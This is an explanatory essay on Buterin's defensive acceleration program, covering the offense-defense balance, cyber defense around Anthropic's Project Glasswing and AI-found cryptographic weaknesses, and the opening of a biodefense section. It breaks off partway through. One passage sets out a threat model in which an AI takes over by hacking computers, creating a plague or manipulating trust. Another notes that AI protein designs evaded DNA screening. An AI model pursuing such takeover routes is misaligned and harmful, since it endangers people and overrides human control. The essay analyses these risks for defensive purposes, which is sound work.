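# Defensive acceleration (d/acc) as a program to harden every domain at once

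## What defensive acceleration proposes

Defensive acceleration (d/acc) is a program for steering technology that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed in November 2023. Its supporters want societies to speed up technologies that protect people, and to prefer versions that do not give more power to a central authority. Buterin divides the work into four domains: physical, biological, cyber and information defense. The program is one answer to the older problem of how to live with dangerous inventions when bans are not fully effective and the benefits of progress are large.

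In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) responded to a manifesto that the investor Marc Andreessen had published a month earlier, which called for faster technological growth and rejected caution as stagnation. Buterin agreed that even a decade of delay would be a great loss, but held that the direction of progress matters as well as its size, and that the pursuit of profit alone will not lead to the right direction. For example, Buterin writes that the ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and that solar panels became cheap because decades of worry about the climate led engineers, companies and governments to work on them.

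### The offense-defense balance

The program depends on the offense-defense balance, which is the ratio of the cost of a successful attack to the cost of preventing it, for a given attacker, defender and aim. Suppose a criminal wants to knock a small company's website offline for a day. Each attempt costs $1,000 and one in ten works, so a success costs the criminal $10,000 on average. Stopping such attacks would cost the company $50,000. The ratio is 10,000 to 50,000, or 0.2, so offense has the advantage, because the defender must spend five dollars for every dollar the attacker spends.

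Suppose a supplier then offers a filtering service that gives the same protection for $5,000. The ratio rises to 2 and defense gains the advantage, although the criminal's tools haven't changed. The ratio also rises when attacks become more expensive. If a free software update cuts the attacker's success rate from one attempt in ten to one in fifty, each success costs the attacker $50,000, and the original ratio rises from 0.2 to 1. These figures are invented and apply only to this pair and this aim. A hospital with hundreds of old machines would pay far more for the same safety.

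Biology is a real case where the ratio is very low. *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions* (Moulange, 2025) explains why, drawing on work by the research organization RAND. One vial of a dangerous pathogen costs much less than billions of vaccine doses. The pathogen copies itself, while the vaccine has to be manufactured and administered. An attacker needs only one agent, but defenders must prepare for more than 1,500 known human pathogens. Defenders do have more money and can mostly work in the open. Moulange concludes that a tool that helps both sides equally, such as AI for designing proteins, does not make anyone safer in this domain, because the other asymmetries remain. Tools that trace an engineered microbe to the laboratory that made it do help, because they deter attackers without helping them. Supporters of d/acc therefore judge a technology by whether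 it shifts the ratio in favor of defense, not just by whether it has good uses.

### Four domains

Buterin first separates the world of atoms from the world of bits, then divides atoms by scale. The large scale is physical defense, which covers both missile shields and infrastructure that keeps working under attack. He considers the infrastructure more underrated, because most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains rather than blast and radiation. The small scale is biological defense, which includes clean indoor air, early detection of outbreaks and fast vaccines.

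For bits, Buterin instead asks how hard it is, in principle, to agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense protects against acts that nearly everyone would recognize as an attack, such as emptying a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Information defense covers cases where reasonable people disagree about whether an attack has even taken place, such as a contested claim about an election. His favorite example of information defense is Community Notes, which attaches a correction to a post on the social network X (formerly Twitter) when users from across the political spectrum approve of it. Warnings about financial scams fall between the two categories.

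This criterion means that a phone can block an intruder by following rules nobody disputes, but a defense against falsehood has to draw on the judgment of a large group that others trust. Buterin therefore describes information defense as the more collective of the two.

An attack can span more than one of the chart's boxes. Malicious software that shuts down a water plant, for example, begins in the cyber domain and ends in the physical one. Buterin also admits that he forced some technologies into the chart. Pol.is, a program that finds statements on which opposing groups agree, helps people reach a decision even when there is no attacker. In 2025 he addressed this by adding another axis to the chart, running from "survive" to "thrive." Solar panels and batteries belong on both sides because they keep a town going when the grid fails and supply cheap power on ordinary days.

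### What the d stands for

Buterin uses the "d" to stand for defensive, differential, decentralized and democratic. "Defensive" refers to the aim of making attacks harder relative to preventing them. "Differential" refers to relative speed. Better protection is of little use if the means of attack improve faster, so supporters have to choose which technologies to speed up and which to leave alone.

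"Decentralized" refers to who holds the defense. A vaccine recipe that any competent laboratory can follow protects people without requiring them to trust a single manufacturer, so Balvi, a biomedical fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, insists that its projects be open source. Another example is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a fact while revealing nothing else. A person can use one to show a website that they are a unique citizen of some country without revealing which citizen, and the website can keep out fake accounts without collecting names. "Democratic" refers to how groups settle contested matters, including through tools like pol.is.

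A year later, in *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) considered what happens when parts of the combination are removed. Without "differential" and "defensive," it becomes a decentralized form of effective accelerationism (e/acc), the movement that wants technology as a whole to go faster. Buterin grants that this may prevent a dictatorship by any one tribe, but argues that where attack stays easy, people live under a constant risk of catastrophe, or someone offers to protect them and then takes permanent control. Buterin debated e/acc's founder, Guillaume Verdon, in April of this year in a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026).

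Buterin argues that without "decentralized" and "democratic," central authorities themselves become a source of danger, and he cites Covid as evidence. Governments funded research that made viruses more dangerous in order to study them, and this research may have started the pandemic. The World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. Coercive measures then produced a political backlash. Whether the research started the pandemic is still unsettled. Even if all of these claims are right, they show that authorities can fail badly, not that decentralized defenders would have done better. Some of the physical defenses on the chart, especially missile shields, are hardly possible without a state to run them.

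Without "acceleration," d/acc would be an attempt to slow technology down. Buterin objects that delay forgoes enormous benefits and is unstable, because whoever cheats gets ahead. He concedes that restraint has worked in places, most famously in nuclear non-proliferation. In *Differential Technology Development*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg reviews a long series of bans, none of them completely effective. He finds that bans tend to hold when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail when people can build the technology cheaply in small places and have strong reasons to, as happened when the US government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s.

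Such measures can still be useful. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, remarks that the locks on a house are worth having even though they will not stop a determined burglar. Buterin moved somewhat toward this view after critics in AI safety told him that superintelligence might be only six years off, too soon for a slow build-up of defenses. In the 2025 essay he favors legal liability for AI harms. If that proved too weak, he would support a means of cutting the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two at a critical moment. He regards both as temporary measures that allow time to build defenses, because what takes a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later.

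### Why the domains belong together

The clearest reason for naming four domains in one program comes from the same discussion of AI, where Buterin gives three ways an AI could take over the world. It could hack our computers, which calls for cyber defense. It could create a "super-plague," which calls for biological defense. Or it could persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another, which calls for information defense. An AI with these abilities could try any of the three, so a society that had prepared for only one would still be exposed.

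This list has no separate entry for the physical domain. The omission is odd because Buterin thinks militaries are the actors most likely to be responsible for an AI catastrophe, and in 2023 he worried at length about robot armies that would obey a dictator without question. A complete list would presumably include physical force as a threat, with shields and resilient infrastructure as the defenses.

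The domains also depend on each other in everyday use. Buterin illustrates this with an imagined outbreak in 2042, in a world where wastewater monitoring and software that scans social media have caught earlier outbreaks. Prediction markets, in which people bet on future events, put the chance of at least 10,000 cases at 60%, and residents take notice. Pocket devices test the air for the virus. A personal AI assistant steers a vulnerable user toward safer restaurants using readings from thousands of strangers, who share them only because cryptography hides their identities. Biological defense in this story needs information defense so that people know what to believe, and cyber defense so that they are willing to share data.

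In the story, about 60% of people follow the basic advice to wear a mask when the tester beeps and stay home when infected. Together with air filters that were already running, this is enough to push transmission below one new infection per case, and the outbreak dies out. The story is fiction and the 60% is Buterin's guess, but the logic is sound for contagious disease, where protecting some people also protects others. It may not hold in other domains, because a missile shelter, for example, doesn't protect the house across the street.

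To get such defenses adopted, Buterin suggests making the owners and operators of equipment liable if an AI hijacks it and uses it to cause catastrophic harm. Anyone who ran a data center or a biology laboratory would then have a reason to secure it, without a regulator telling them how.

### Where the idea came from and what became of it

Sandberg finds an early precedent in the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of aggression, and they developed and spread techniques for defending cities to make conquest impractical. The modern version of the idea is called differential technological development. According to Nielsen, the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2002 paper, where it meant slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Bostrom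 wanted defenses against nanotechnology in place before many independent powers had the means to attack.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned this into a proposal for research funders and regulators, based on the relative timing of inventions. They look for technologies that lower the risk from others. Some make a risky technology safer, as carbon capture does for a power plant, some defend against its effects, and some, such as low-emission energy, remove the need for it. Sandberg, a co-author, illustrates the effect of timing by suggesting that if vaccines had come before long sea voyages, the great epidemics in the Americas could have been avoided.

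Buterin says that for effective altruists, d/acc is a re-branding of this principle with more weight on liberal and democratic values. That emphasis sets d/acc apart from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk. The paper also counted an advance as favorable when responsible countries make it, even if it helps offense and defense equally. Buterin distrusts this reliance on responsible countries, noting that enthusiasm for American military technology assumes America will reliably be on the right side, now and in the future.

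Deciding what counts as defensive remains difficult. Nielsen gives several awkward cases, including a missile shield that protects a country but may also free it to strike first, and a vaccine that becomes a weapon if one group withholds it from another. Buterin replies that blurred edges do not refute a principle, and that "freedom" has blurred edges too. This reply works for air filters and software repairs, which make up most of his examples. It works less well for missile defense, where the ambiguity is central. Nielsen's advice to have independent people regularly re-examine each classification seems like a minimum requirement.

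Missile defense is, however, a leading example in def/acc, the best-known offshoot of d/acc. Matt Clifford announced a def/acc program at Entrepreneur First, a London investor that helps individuals start companies, in *Introducing def/acc at EF* (2024). Clifford, who had helped the UK government set up its AI Safety Institute, distinguishes between trying to "blunt the spear" by banning or regulating a dangerous technology and trying to "strengthen the shield." The program offered founders a stipend for 12 weeks, then offered those it selected $125,000 for 8% of their company and another $125,000 on terms to be set later. Its advisers included Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic, and RAND's chief executive Jason Matheny. Clifford recommends and quotes Buterin's essay but does not include decentralization among the aims.

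The shortened version has spread. 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, advertised Clifford's program to listeners of its interview with Buterin, as though the program and Buterin's d/acc were one project. Microsoft gave the program's startups cloud computing credits and described their theme as "defensive acceleration." Clifford has since defined def/acc, in words that Moulange quotes, as "building the infrastructure for the future where our values win," whereas Buterin's version is meant to work regardless of who wins.

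The missing word matters most for AI models that can help both attackers and defenders. Moulange wants vetted defenders in government, industry and universities to get the newest models first, since open access favors attackers wherever attack is cheap. But early access also strengthens whoever decides who gets it. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, makes a similar complaint about a plan for safety-minded AI companies to race ahead of their rivals, pause, make their system safe and release it at the last moment. He says that calling it a plan for "the good guys" does not distinguish it from open attempts at domination. His alternative, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), combines public access to models with distributed defenses, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders. Moulange has the stronger case for biology,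 at least while attack there costs so much less than defense. Buterin himself warned in 2025 that decentralization without a defensive advantage ends in catastrophe or a self-appointed protector.

Neither version settles how broad the protection must be. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, observed that safety is often a public good that markets undersupply, and that Buterin does not specify what changes to markets would correct this. It is therefore uncertain whether defenses in all four domains can protect everyone and everything exposed. It is also unclear which domain is furthest behind. If only some domains are hardened, attackers may switch targets, and rival states may see a neighbor's new defenses as a threat.

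## Cyber defense: finding and fixing flaws before attackers use them

Cyber defense is the domain where defenders have the best hope of winning outright. Many intrusions depend on a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend, such as reading private files. The program's maker can correct the mistake and copy the correction to a million machines for almost nothing. Better code takes away one of the cheapest ways to reach many victims at once, though criminals can still steal passwords and trick employees into sending money.

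Protecting a machine from a software flaw takes four steps. Someone has to find the flaw, the program's maintainers have to write a fix that doesn't break anything else, they have to release it, and the machine's owner has to install it. Often there are more steps, because programs contain other programs. Suppose a volunteer maintains a small piece of code for opening image files, and a company has built that code into its software for viewing X-rays. The volunteer fixes a flaw in a week. The company takes three months to test the change and release a new version, and a hospital waits another six weeks for a quiet weekend to install it. In total, the hospital is exposed for more than four months.

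A delay of this kind caused damage in 2017. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows that March. In May, WannaCry, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine, spread through computers whose owners had not installed the fix, and English hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments.

### The argument for bug-free code

Buterin's case for optimism starts with a thought experiment in which anyone can run a tool that finds every flaw in any piece of code. Attackers would run it on everything, but developers have their code first, so they would find and fix every flaw before release. The released code would then have no bugs, and attackers running the same tool on it would find nothing.

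This reverses Moulange's rule for biology, that a tool which helps both sides equally makes nobody safer. In software, an equal improvement on both sides can favor defenders if it goes far enough, because fixing a flaw removes it for everyone. Open access to the tool also matters. If only large companies had it, they would fix their own products while small firms and volunteers kept releasing flawed code, and anyone who stole the tool could search all that code for flaws.

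Real tools are imperfect, however, and billions of machines already run old code. A simple model shows how much these two facts matter.

### What happens before the tool is perfect

If a program has V flaws and each side independently finds a share f of them, the attacker finds V·f. The defender has found and fixed a share f of those, which leaves the attacker with V·f·(1 − f).

If a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds a tenth of them, the attacker finds 100, but the defender has already fixed about 10 of those, so 90 remain usable. If each side finds half, the attacker finds 500 and 250 remain usable. If each finds nine tenths, the number falls back to 90, and if each finds all of them, it is zero. The number peaks when each side finds half, so moving from poor tools to middling ones makes the program less safe, even though both sides improve equally.

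Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe reached the same general result in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). They modeled how the balance changes as attackers and defenders both invest more, in ground invasions and in cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, increasing investment favors offense at first and defense once investment is high enough, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling. AI that searches code for flaws has much the same effect as a large increase in investment by both sides, so their result suggests a dangerous period followed by a safer one.

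Their second stage depends on defenders using what they find. Let q be the share of machines that install the fixes. The average number of usable flaws per machine is then V·f·(1 − q·f). With q = 0.7 and a perfect tool, an average of 0.3V usable flaws remain per machine. The table gives the result for a program with 100 flaws.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Every machine installs fixes | 70% install fixes | 40% install fixes |
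|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 30% | 21 | 24 | 26 |
| 50% | 25 | 33 | 40 |
| 70% | 21 | 36 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 33 | 58 |
| 100% | 0 | 30 | 60 |

Better tools reduce the average number of flaws an attacker can use only once f passes 1/(2q). That threshold is 0.5 at full coverage and about 0.71 at 70% coverage, where the decline beyond it is small. At 50% coverage or less, every improvement in the tools helps the attacker. The averages also hide large differences between machines. With a perfect tool and 70% coverage, seven machines in ten have no usable flaws and the other three have all 100, and an attacker usually needs only one vulnerable machine.

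The model leaves out the new flaws that developers add to V as they write code. It also assumes that the two sides search independently, which they probably don't. If they use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps defenders because attackers will find fewer flaws that defenders missed. If both sides find exactly the same flaws, the V·f·(1 − q) that remain are those whose fixes haven't been installed.

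Defenders and attackers also don't have to improve at the same time. Suppose defenders find 90% of flaws while attackers still find 30%, and 70% of machines install fixes. About 11 flaws in 100 remain usable by attackers. Once attackers also find 90%, that number rises to 33, or to only 13 if owners have by then raised the share of machines that install fixes to 95%. The value of a head start for defenders therefore depends largely on how many fixes are installed before it ends.

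### Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to create such a head start in April 2026. It did not want to release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent its misuse. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organizations that build or maintain widely used software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, these partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in about a month. Several told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The program later added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body.

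Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser gives a rough idea of what f was. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. If Mozilla searched about equally hard both times, the older model had found fewer than one in ten of the flaws present. In October, Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) reported that a newer, unreleased model still found critical flaws in major browsers and operating systems. Both cases suggest that, at least until this year, tools were in the upper rows of the table, where better tools help attackers.

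People disagree about how large a step Mythos Preview was. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, combining about fifteen benchmarks and putting the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend. But most of those benchmarks measure how well a model can build an exploit, a working method of using a flaw once someone has found it. Epoch AI considered the practical gain in finding flaws unclear. The difference matters because attackers need working exploits, while defenders mostly need to know where the flaws are. Exploits also help defenders by proving that a reported flaw is real and showing how urgent it is.

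The security writer Bruce Schneier is more dismissive. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called the program a "fantastic PR move," denied that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objected that the company withholds the details. Withholding them is hard to avoid while the flaws are unpatched. Anthropic's partial answer is a public ledger that lists a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding. Once the details are published, outsiders can check them against the fingerprint to confirm that Anthropic had the finding on a given date, but until then they can't judge its quality.

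Other testers had mixed results. The network security company Palo Alto Networks found that about 30% of the flaws the new models reported in its products were false alarms, though the rate fell as the company taught the models about its systems, according to Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). In curl, a widely installed data-transfer program, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and several false alarms. This could count against the tool, or it could mean that curl has few flaws left after its developers have hunted them for decades, which is the condition Buterin hopes all software will reach.

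In November, the security vendor VulnCheck published a harsher count. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found that 442 entries in the public catalog of known flaws, about 0.5% of those published this year, came from Anthropic, and that attackers had used only two of them. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated, but the low number is equally consistent with success, since attackers will rarely use flaws that defenders find and fix first. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) checked the criticism against Anthropic's figures and found that part of it rests on a misreading. The public figures also omit flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products.

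### Fixing is slower than finding

Outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the program, in which Anthropic searches code that anyone may use and reports flaws to its maintainers. The table compares the first count, which Openwall (2026), the host of a security mailing list, recorded in May, with the figures Anthropic (2026) published on its dashboard in November. The number of candidate flaws for May comes from the progress report.

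| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number still unpatched tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,500. VulnCheck counts fewer fixes, 217, because it includes only entries marked as fixed in the public ledger.

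Some flaws drop out at each step between discovery and patching because people have to do the work. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the candidates by November and confirmed 94% of them as real. Most reports, however, went straight to maintainers without that check, and Anthropic acknowledges that they may contain false alarms, which the maintainers then have to sort out. The curl maintainers rejected 19 of 34 such reports, confirmed six as minor and had nine left to assess. Some maintainers of other projects asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

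In May, Anthropic said that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That average presumably excludes the thousands of flaws that were still unpatched. Companies fix their own code much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool Anthropic sells to businesses, patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

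The backlog of flaws waiting to be fixed is longest in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. This is awkward for d/acc, because open-source software fits its preference for decentralized defenses better than almost anything else. Better tools for finding flaws won't shorten the backlog unless someone pays for maintainers' time or the tools also write patches that maintainers can trust.

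Releasing a patch also puts users who haven't updated at risk, because attackers can study it to find the flaw in the older version. By convention, whoever finds a flaw waits 90 days before publishing the details, or about 45 days after a patch appears, so that users have time to update. Anthropic plans to cut the waiting period for serious flaws to 30 days in January 2027. A shorter deadline pushes maintainers to patch faster, but exposes users when maintainers can't keep up.

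Attackers were already moving faster than defenders before the newest AI models appeared. Mandiant, a Google-owned security firm, estimated that the average time between a patch and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Verizon's 2024 report on data breaches found that organizations took about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on the US government's list of flaws known to be under attack. The two studies covered different sets of flaws, but that doesn't explain a difference of 50 days. An eight-week delay did limited harm when attackers also needed two months, but it does far more when they need days. AI that builds exploits speeds up attackers before it speeds up defenders.

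Some machines never get a fix. Makers of home routers, security cameras and industrial controllers stop supporting them after a few years or go out of business, but the devices keep running. Hospitals keep expensive scanners that depend on outdated operating systems. These machines limit how high q can go, however good the bug finder is. If one machine in ten can't receive updates, even a perfect bug finder leaves that tenth exposed. The owner can replace such a device, or cut it off from the internet and the rest of the network.

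For this reason Anthropic's progress report also recommends measures that limit what an attacker can do with an unpatched flaw. They include safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and thorough logs that help staff notice an intruder.

Defenders probably have little time. The UK government estimated this year that the cyber abilities of AI models were doubling every four months, and others put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones, according to IAPS's policy paper *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*. In early November, seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched about one in eight of the reported open-source flaws. In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat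 warning* (2026).

### Removing whole classes of flaws

Developers can also build software in which certain flaws cannot occur, so they don't have to find and fix each one before attackers use it. Three methods do this for different kinds of mistakes.

The most practical method is memory-safe code. In older programming languages such as C, a program can read or write past the end of the space set aside for data, or keep using space it has already released. Attackers can use such errors to take control of the machine. Languages such as Rust prevent nearly all of them, mostly by rejecting code that might contain them before it can run. About two thirds of the catalog entries on Anthropic's dashboard are memory errors, so memory-safe code would have prevented most of the flaws listed there. Google reported that memory errors fell from 76% of Android vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, after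 its engineers began writing most new code in memory-safe languages. They did not need to rewrite everything, because most flaws are in new code. Still, browsers and operating systems consist largely of C and its relative C++, and protection is weaker wherever new code has to work with the old.

Memory safety doesn't prevent logic errors. One of the most serious flaws that Mythos Preview found was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used by billions of devices. The flaw would have let an attacker forge the certificates a browser uses to recognize a bank's real website. The library checked those certificates incorrectly, an error that could occur in any programming language.

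Formal verification can catch errors of that kind. Developers specify mathematically what a program must do, then prove that the code does it for all possible inputs, with a computer checking every step of the proof. Testing covers only the inputs someone thought to try. The best-known example of formal verification is seL4, the core of an operating system, whose proof covered about 8,700 lines of C and took roughly 20 person-years. Linux, by comparison, has tens of millions of lines. Verified code is still a tiny fraction of all software, and it is mostly in cryptography and a few safety-critical systems.

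AI could change this, since it can now write long machine-checkable proofs in mathematics. Someone still has to decide what to prove. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a blog post by a cryptographer, points out that such proofs depend heavily on how the statement is formulated, and that checking the formulation often takes human experts. If the specification for wolfSSL had also omitted the missing check, a correct proof would not have revealed the flaw.

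Secure hardware addresses a third kind of weakness. A special chip in a phone can hold a secret key and use it without ever releasing it, so an intruder who controls the rest of the phone can't copy the key. Physical security keys also check which website is asking for a login, so they give nothing to a fake one. Newer processors can catch many memory errors while a program is running, which protects old code that nobody will rewrite. But these protections arrive only when people buy new devices, and a flaw in the chip may be impossible to patch.

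### Weaknesses in the mathematics

All of this assumes that the underlying cryptography is sound. Encryption and digital signatures rely on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time, such as factoring the product of two large prime numbers. Engineers already planned to replace many of these methods because a large quantum computer could break them. NIST, the US standards institute, has published post-quantum cryptography standards based on different mathematical problems.

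AI has put pressure on the old methods sooner than expected. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and improved an attack on a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected "some cryptography currently in use" but posed no immediate and widespread threat.

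Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement, saying that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They said the weaknesses lie in the mathematics, have always existed, and are not shared by the post-quantum standards. The companies did not name the affected methods and are not publishing how they found the weaknesses. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that Ollie Whitehouse, the technical chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the discovery new and valid.

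The labs have not broken internet encryption, but they believe they plausibly could with enough computing power, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The Trump administration asked them to pause this work, partly out of fear that China might steal the results, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The labs counter with the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. Two companies found weaknesses separately, within months of each other, which supports her argument, since a third lab could presumably do the same. Theft is still a serious worry, because a stolen method would save a rival time. Disclosing that the weaknesses exist while keeping the methods secret seems a reasonable compromise while the encryption is being replaced.

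Defenders have found this flaw and the fix already exists, so in the model everything now depends on q. The affected mathematics is the same on every machine that uses it, so one successful method would work against all the machines that have not switched. President Trump's June executive order gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish switching, with earlier deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). In October, government auditors found the agencies lagging (Geller, 2026, *US government lagging in transition to post-quantum encryption, GAO finds*). Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the switch of their own systems forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

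The replacements are also uncertain. Shortly before the government's warning, Anthropic published theoretical results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new standards. The company said the results have no practical consequences today but lower its long-term confidence in the type of lattice concerned. NIST (2026) assessed the results and remains confident in its standards. If the standards later proved weak, owners would have to replace their cryptography again, so it is worth paying for systems that can switch methods without new hardware. The NSA warned that equipment bought without post-quantum protection may need costly replacement.

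Installing new encryption late also puts earlier data at risk. The NSA says that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read once they can. A hospital that switches in 2031 cannot protect records that someone copied in transit in 2026.

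## Biological defense: detection, clean air, protective equipment and vaccines

A vaccine is the closest thing biological defense has to a software update, but it usually works against one pathogen and only in people who have taken it. Defenders therefore combine several layers, each of which stops some attacks or infections. The MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt set out an early version of this model in *Delay, Detect, Defend*. In October 2026, Scharfman and Strahle named four layers in *Biosecurity Strategy*, a guide for people who want to work in the field: delay, detect, withstand and combat. Delaying means keeping dangerous materials away from attackers. The other three layers apply once an outbreak has begun.

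The usual measure of an outbreak is the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows while R is above 1 and dies out once R stays below 1. In a population with no immunity, R was about 3 for the first strain of Covid and is 12 to 18 for measles.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories buy custom-made DNA from specialist companies. A person who wanted to build a known virus without a sample would probably need to do the same, so these companies are well placed to stop an attack before it starts. To screen an order, the company compares it with a list of dangerous sequences and checks that the customer is a real laboratory with a good reason to order.

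Members of the gene-synthesis industry's main consortium screen orders voluntarily and say they account for about 80% of the market. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 flu. AI has added a second problem, because screening software mostly looks for close matches to known threats. In 2025 a Microsoft-led team showed in *Science* that protein-design tools could propose altered sequences that the software did not reliably flag. Before publishing, the team worked with the software's makers on a fix, after which the programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

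Amodei wrote in January that no federal rule required American companies to screen DNA orders. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* reports that the government has since adopted a policy for the science it funds. The article calls the system workable and urges Congress to extend it to all other buyers. Attackers are unlikely to be spending federal grants, so the policy still doesn't cover the buyers who matter most. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, finds support for a legal requirement in both parties and in the industry, but warns of gridlock in Congress. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are making similar efforts. Hopkins expects that if the United States made screening a condition of selling there, many foreign companies would adopt it without a treaty.

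*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026), a post by the biosecurity organization Sentinel Bio, gives targets for 2030. The targets are for more than 80% of companies, including makers of benchtop DNA printers, to screen both orders and customers, and for 90% of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applies to the companies that screen, about 72% of all companies would stop a dangerous order, and an attacker who picked a company at random would have about a 28% chance of success, compared with about 95% in the MIT test.

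That would be a large improvement for a single attempt, but an attacker who could keep trying other companies would eventually succeed. The targets therefore include keeping attackers uncertain about which companies are lax. Investigating refusals would also help. Analysts at RAND want DNA suppliers, AI companies and government agencies to pool their warning signs, since a suspicious order may seem insignificant to a company that sees nothing else.

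### Noticing an outbreak early

Infected people shed genetic material from the pathogen, often before they feel ill, and much of it ends up in sewage. Laboratories can cheaply test wastewater for a list of known pathogens. They can also sequence all the genetic material in a sample, a method called metagenomic sequencing, which can reveal a pathogen nobody was looking for. This costs more because nearly all the genetic material in sewage comes from harmless bacteria, and only a tiny fraction would come from a new virus.

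The best-known measurement of the time gained comes from New Haven, Connecticut, where a Yale team tracked Covid in sewage sludge in the spring of 2020. The sludge signal ran six to eight days ahead of published case counts, but at most two days ahead of cases counted by test date. Most of the gain came from avoiding delays in reporting test results. Sewage monitoring would give less extra warning of known diseases in a place with fast clinical reporting, but it would still help with a disease that has no test.

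Detecting a pathogen even a few days earlier matters when it spreads fast. If each infected person infects nine others on average (an R of 9) and each round of infection takes five days, new infections grow about 22-fold in a week. At an R of 3, they grow about fivefold. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that monitoring social media for reports of illness might have revealed Covid a month earlier, though that figure is his guess. He also wants many independent groups to run detection, so that a government can't hide an outbreak on its territory.

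The United States has one of the larger systems. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects wastewater data from more than a thousand sites, and a separate program samples travelers and aircraft. Nearly all the routine testing looks for known pathogens. The administration's 2026 budget proposal would have cut the wastewater program from about $125 million a year to $25 million. *Deterrence by Resilience*, published in August by Harvard's Belfer Center, calls instead for legal requirements on how much of the country monitoring covers and how fast it must detect an outbreak, along with a trust fund that pays out automatically in an emergency. *A New National Purpose*, from the Tony Blair Institute, urges British ministers to pay for wastewater monitoring at airports.

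### Cleaning indoor air

Most respiratory viruses spread mainly indoors, where small particles from an infected person's breath can float for an hour or more. The amount of virus in a room depends on how fast people breathe it out and how fast ventilation, filters and natural decay remove it. These removal rates add together. Suppose ventilation and decay together clear the room once an hour. A portable filter that cleans all the air five times an hour raises the total to six, and the amount of virus falls by five sixths.

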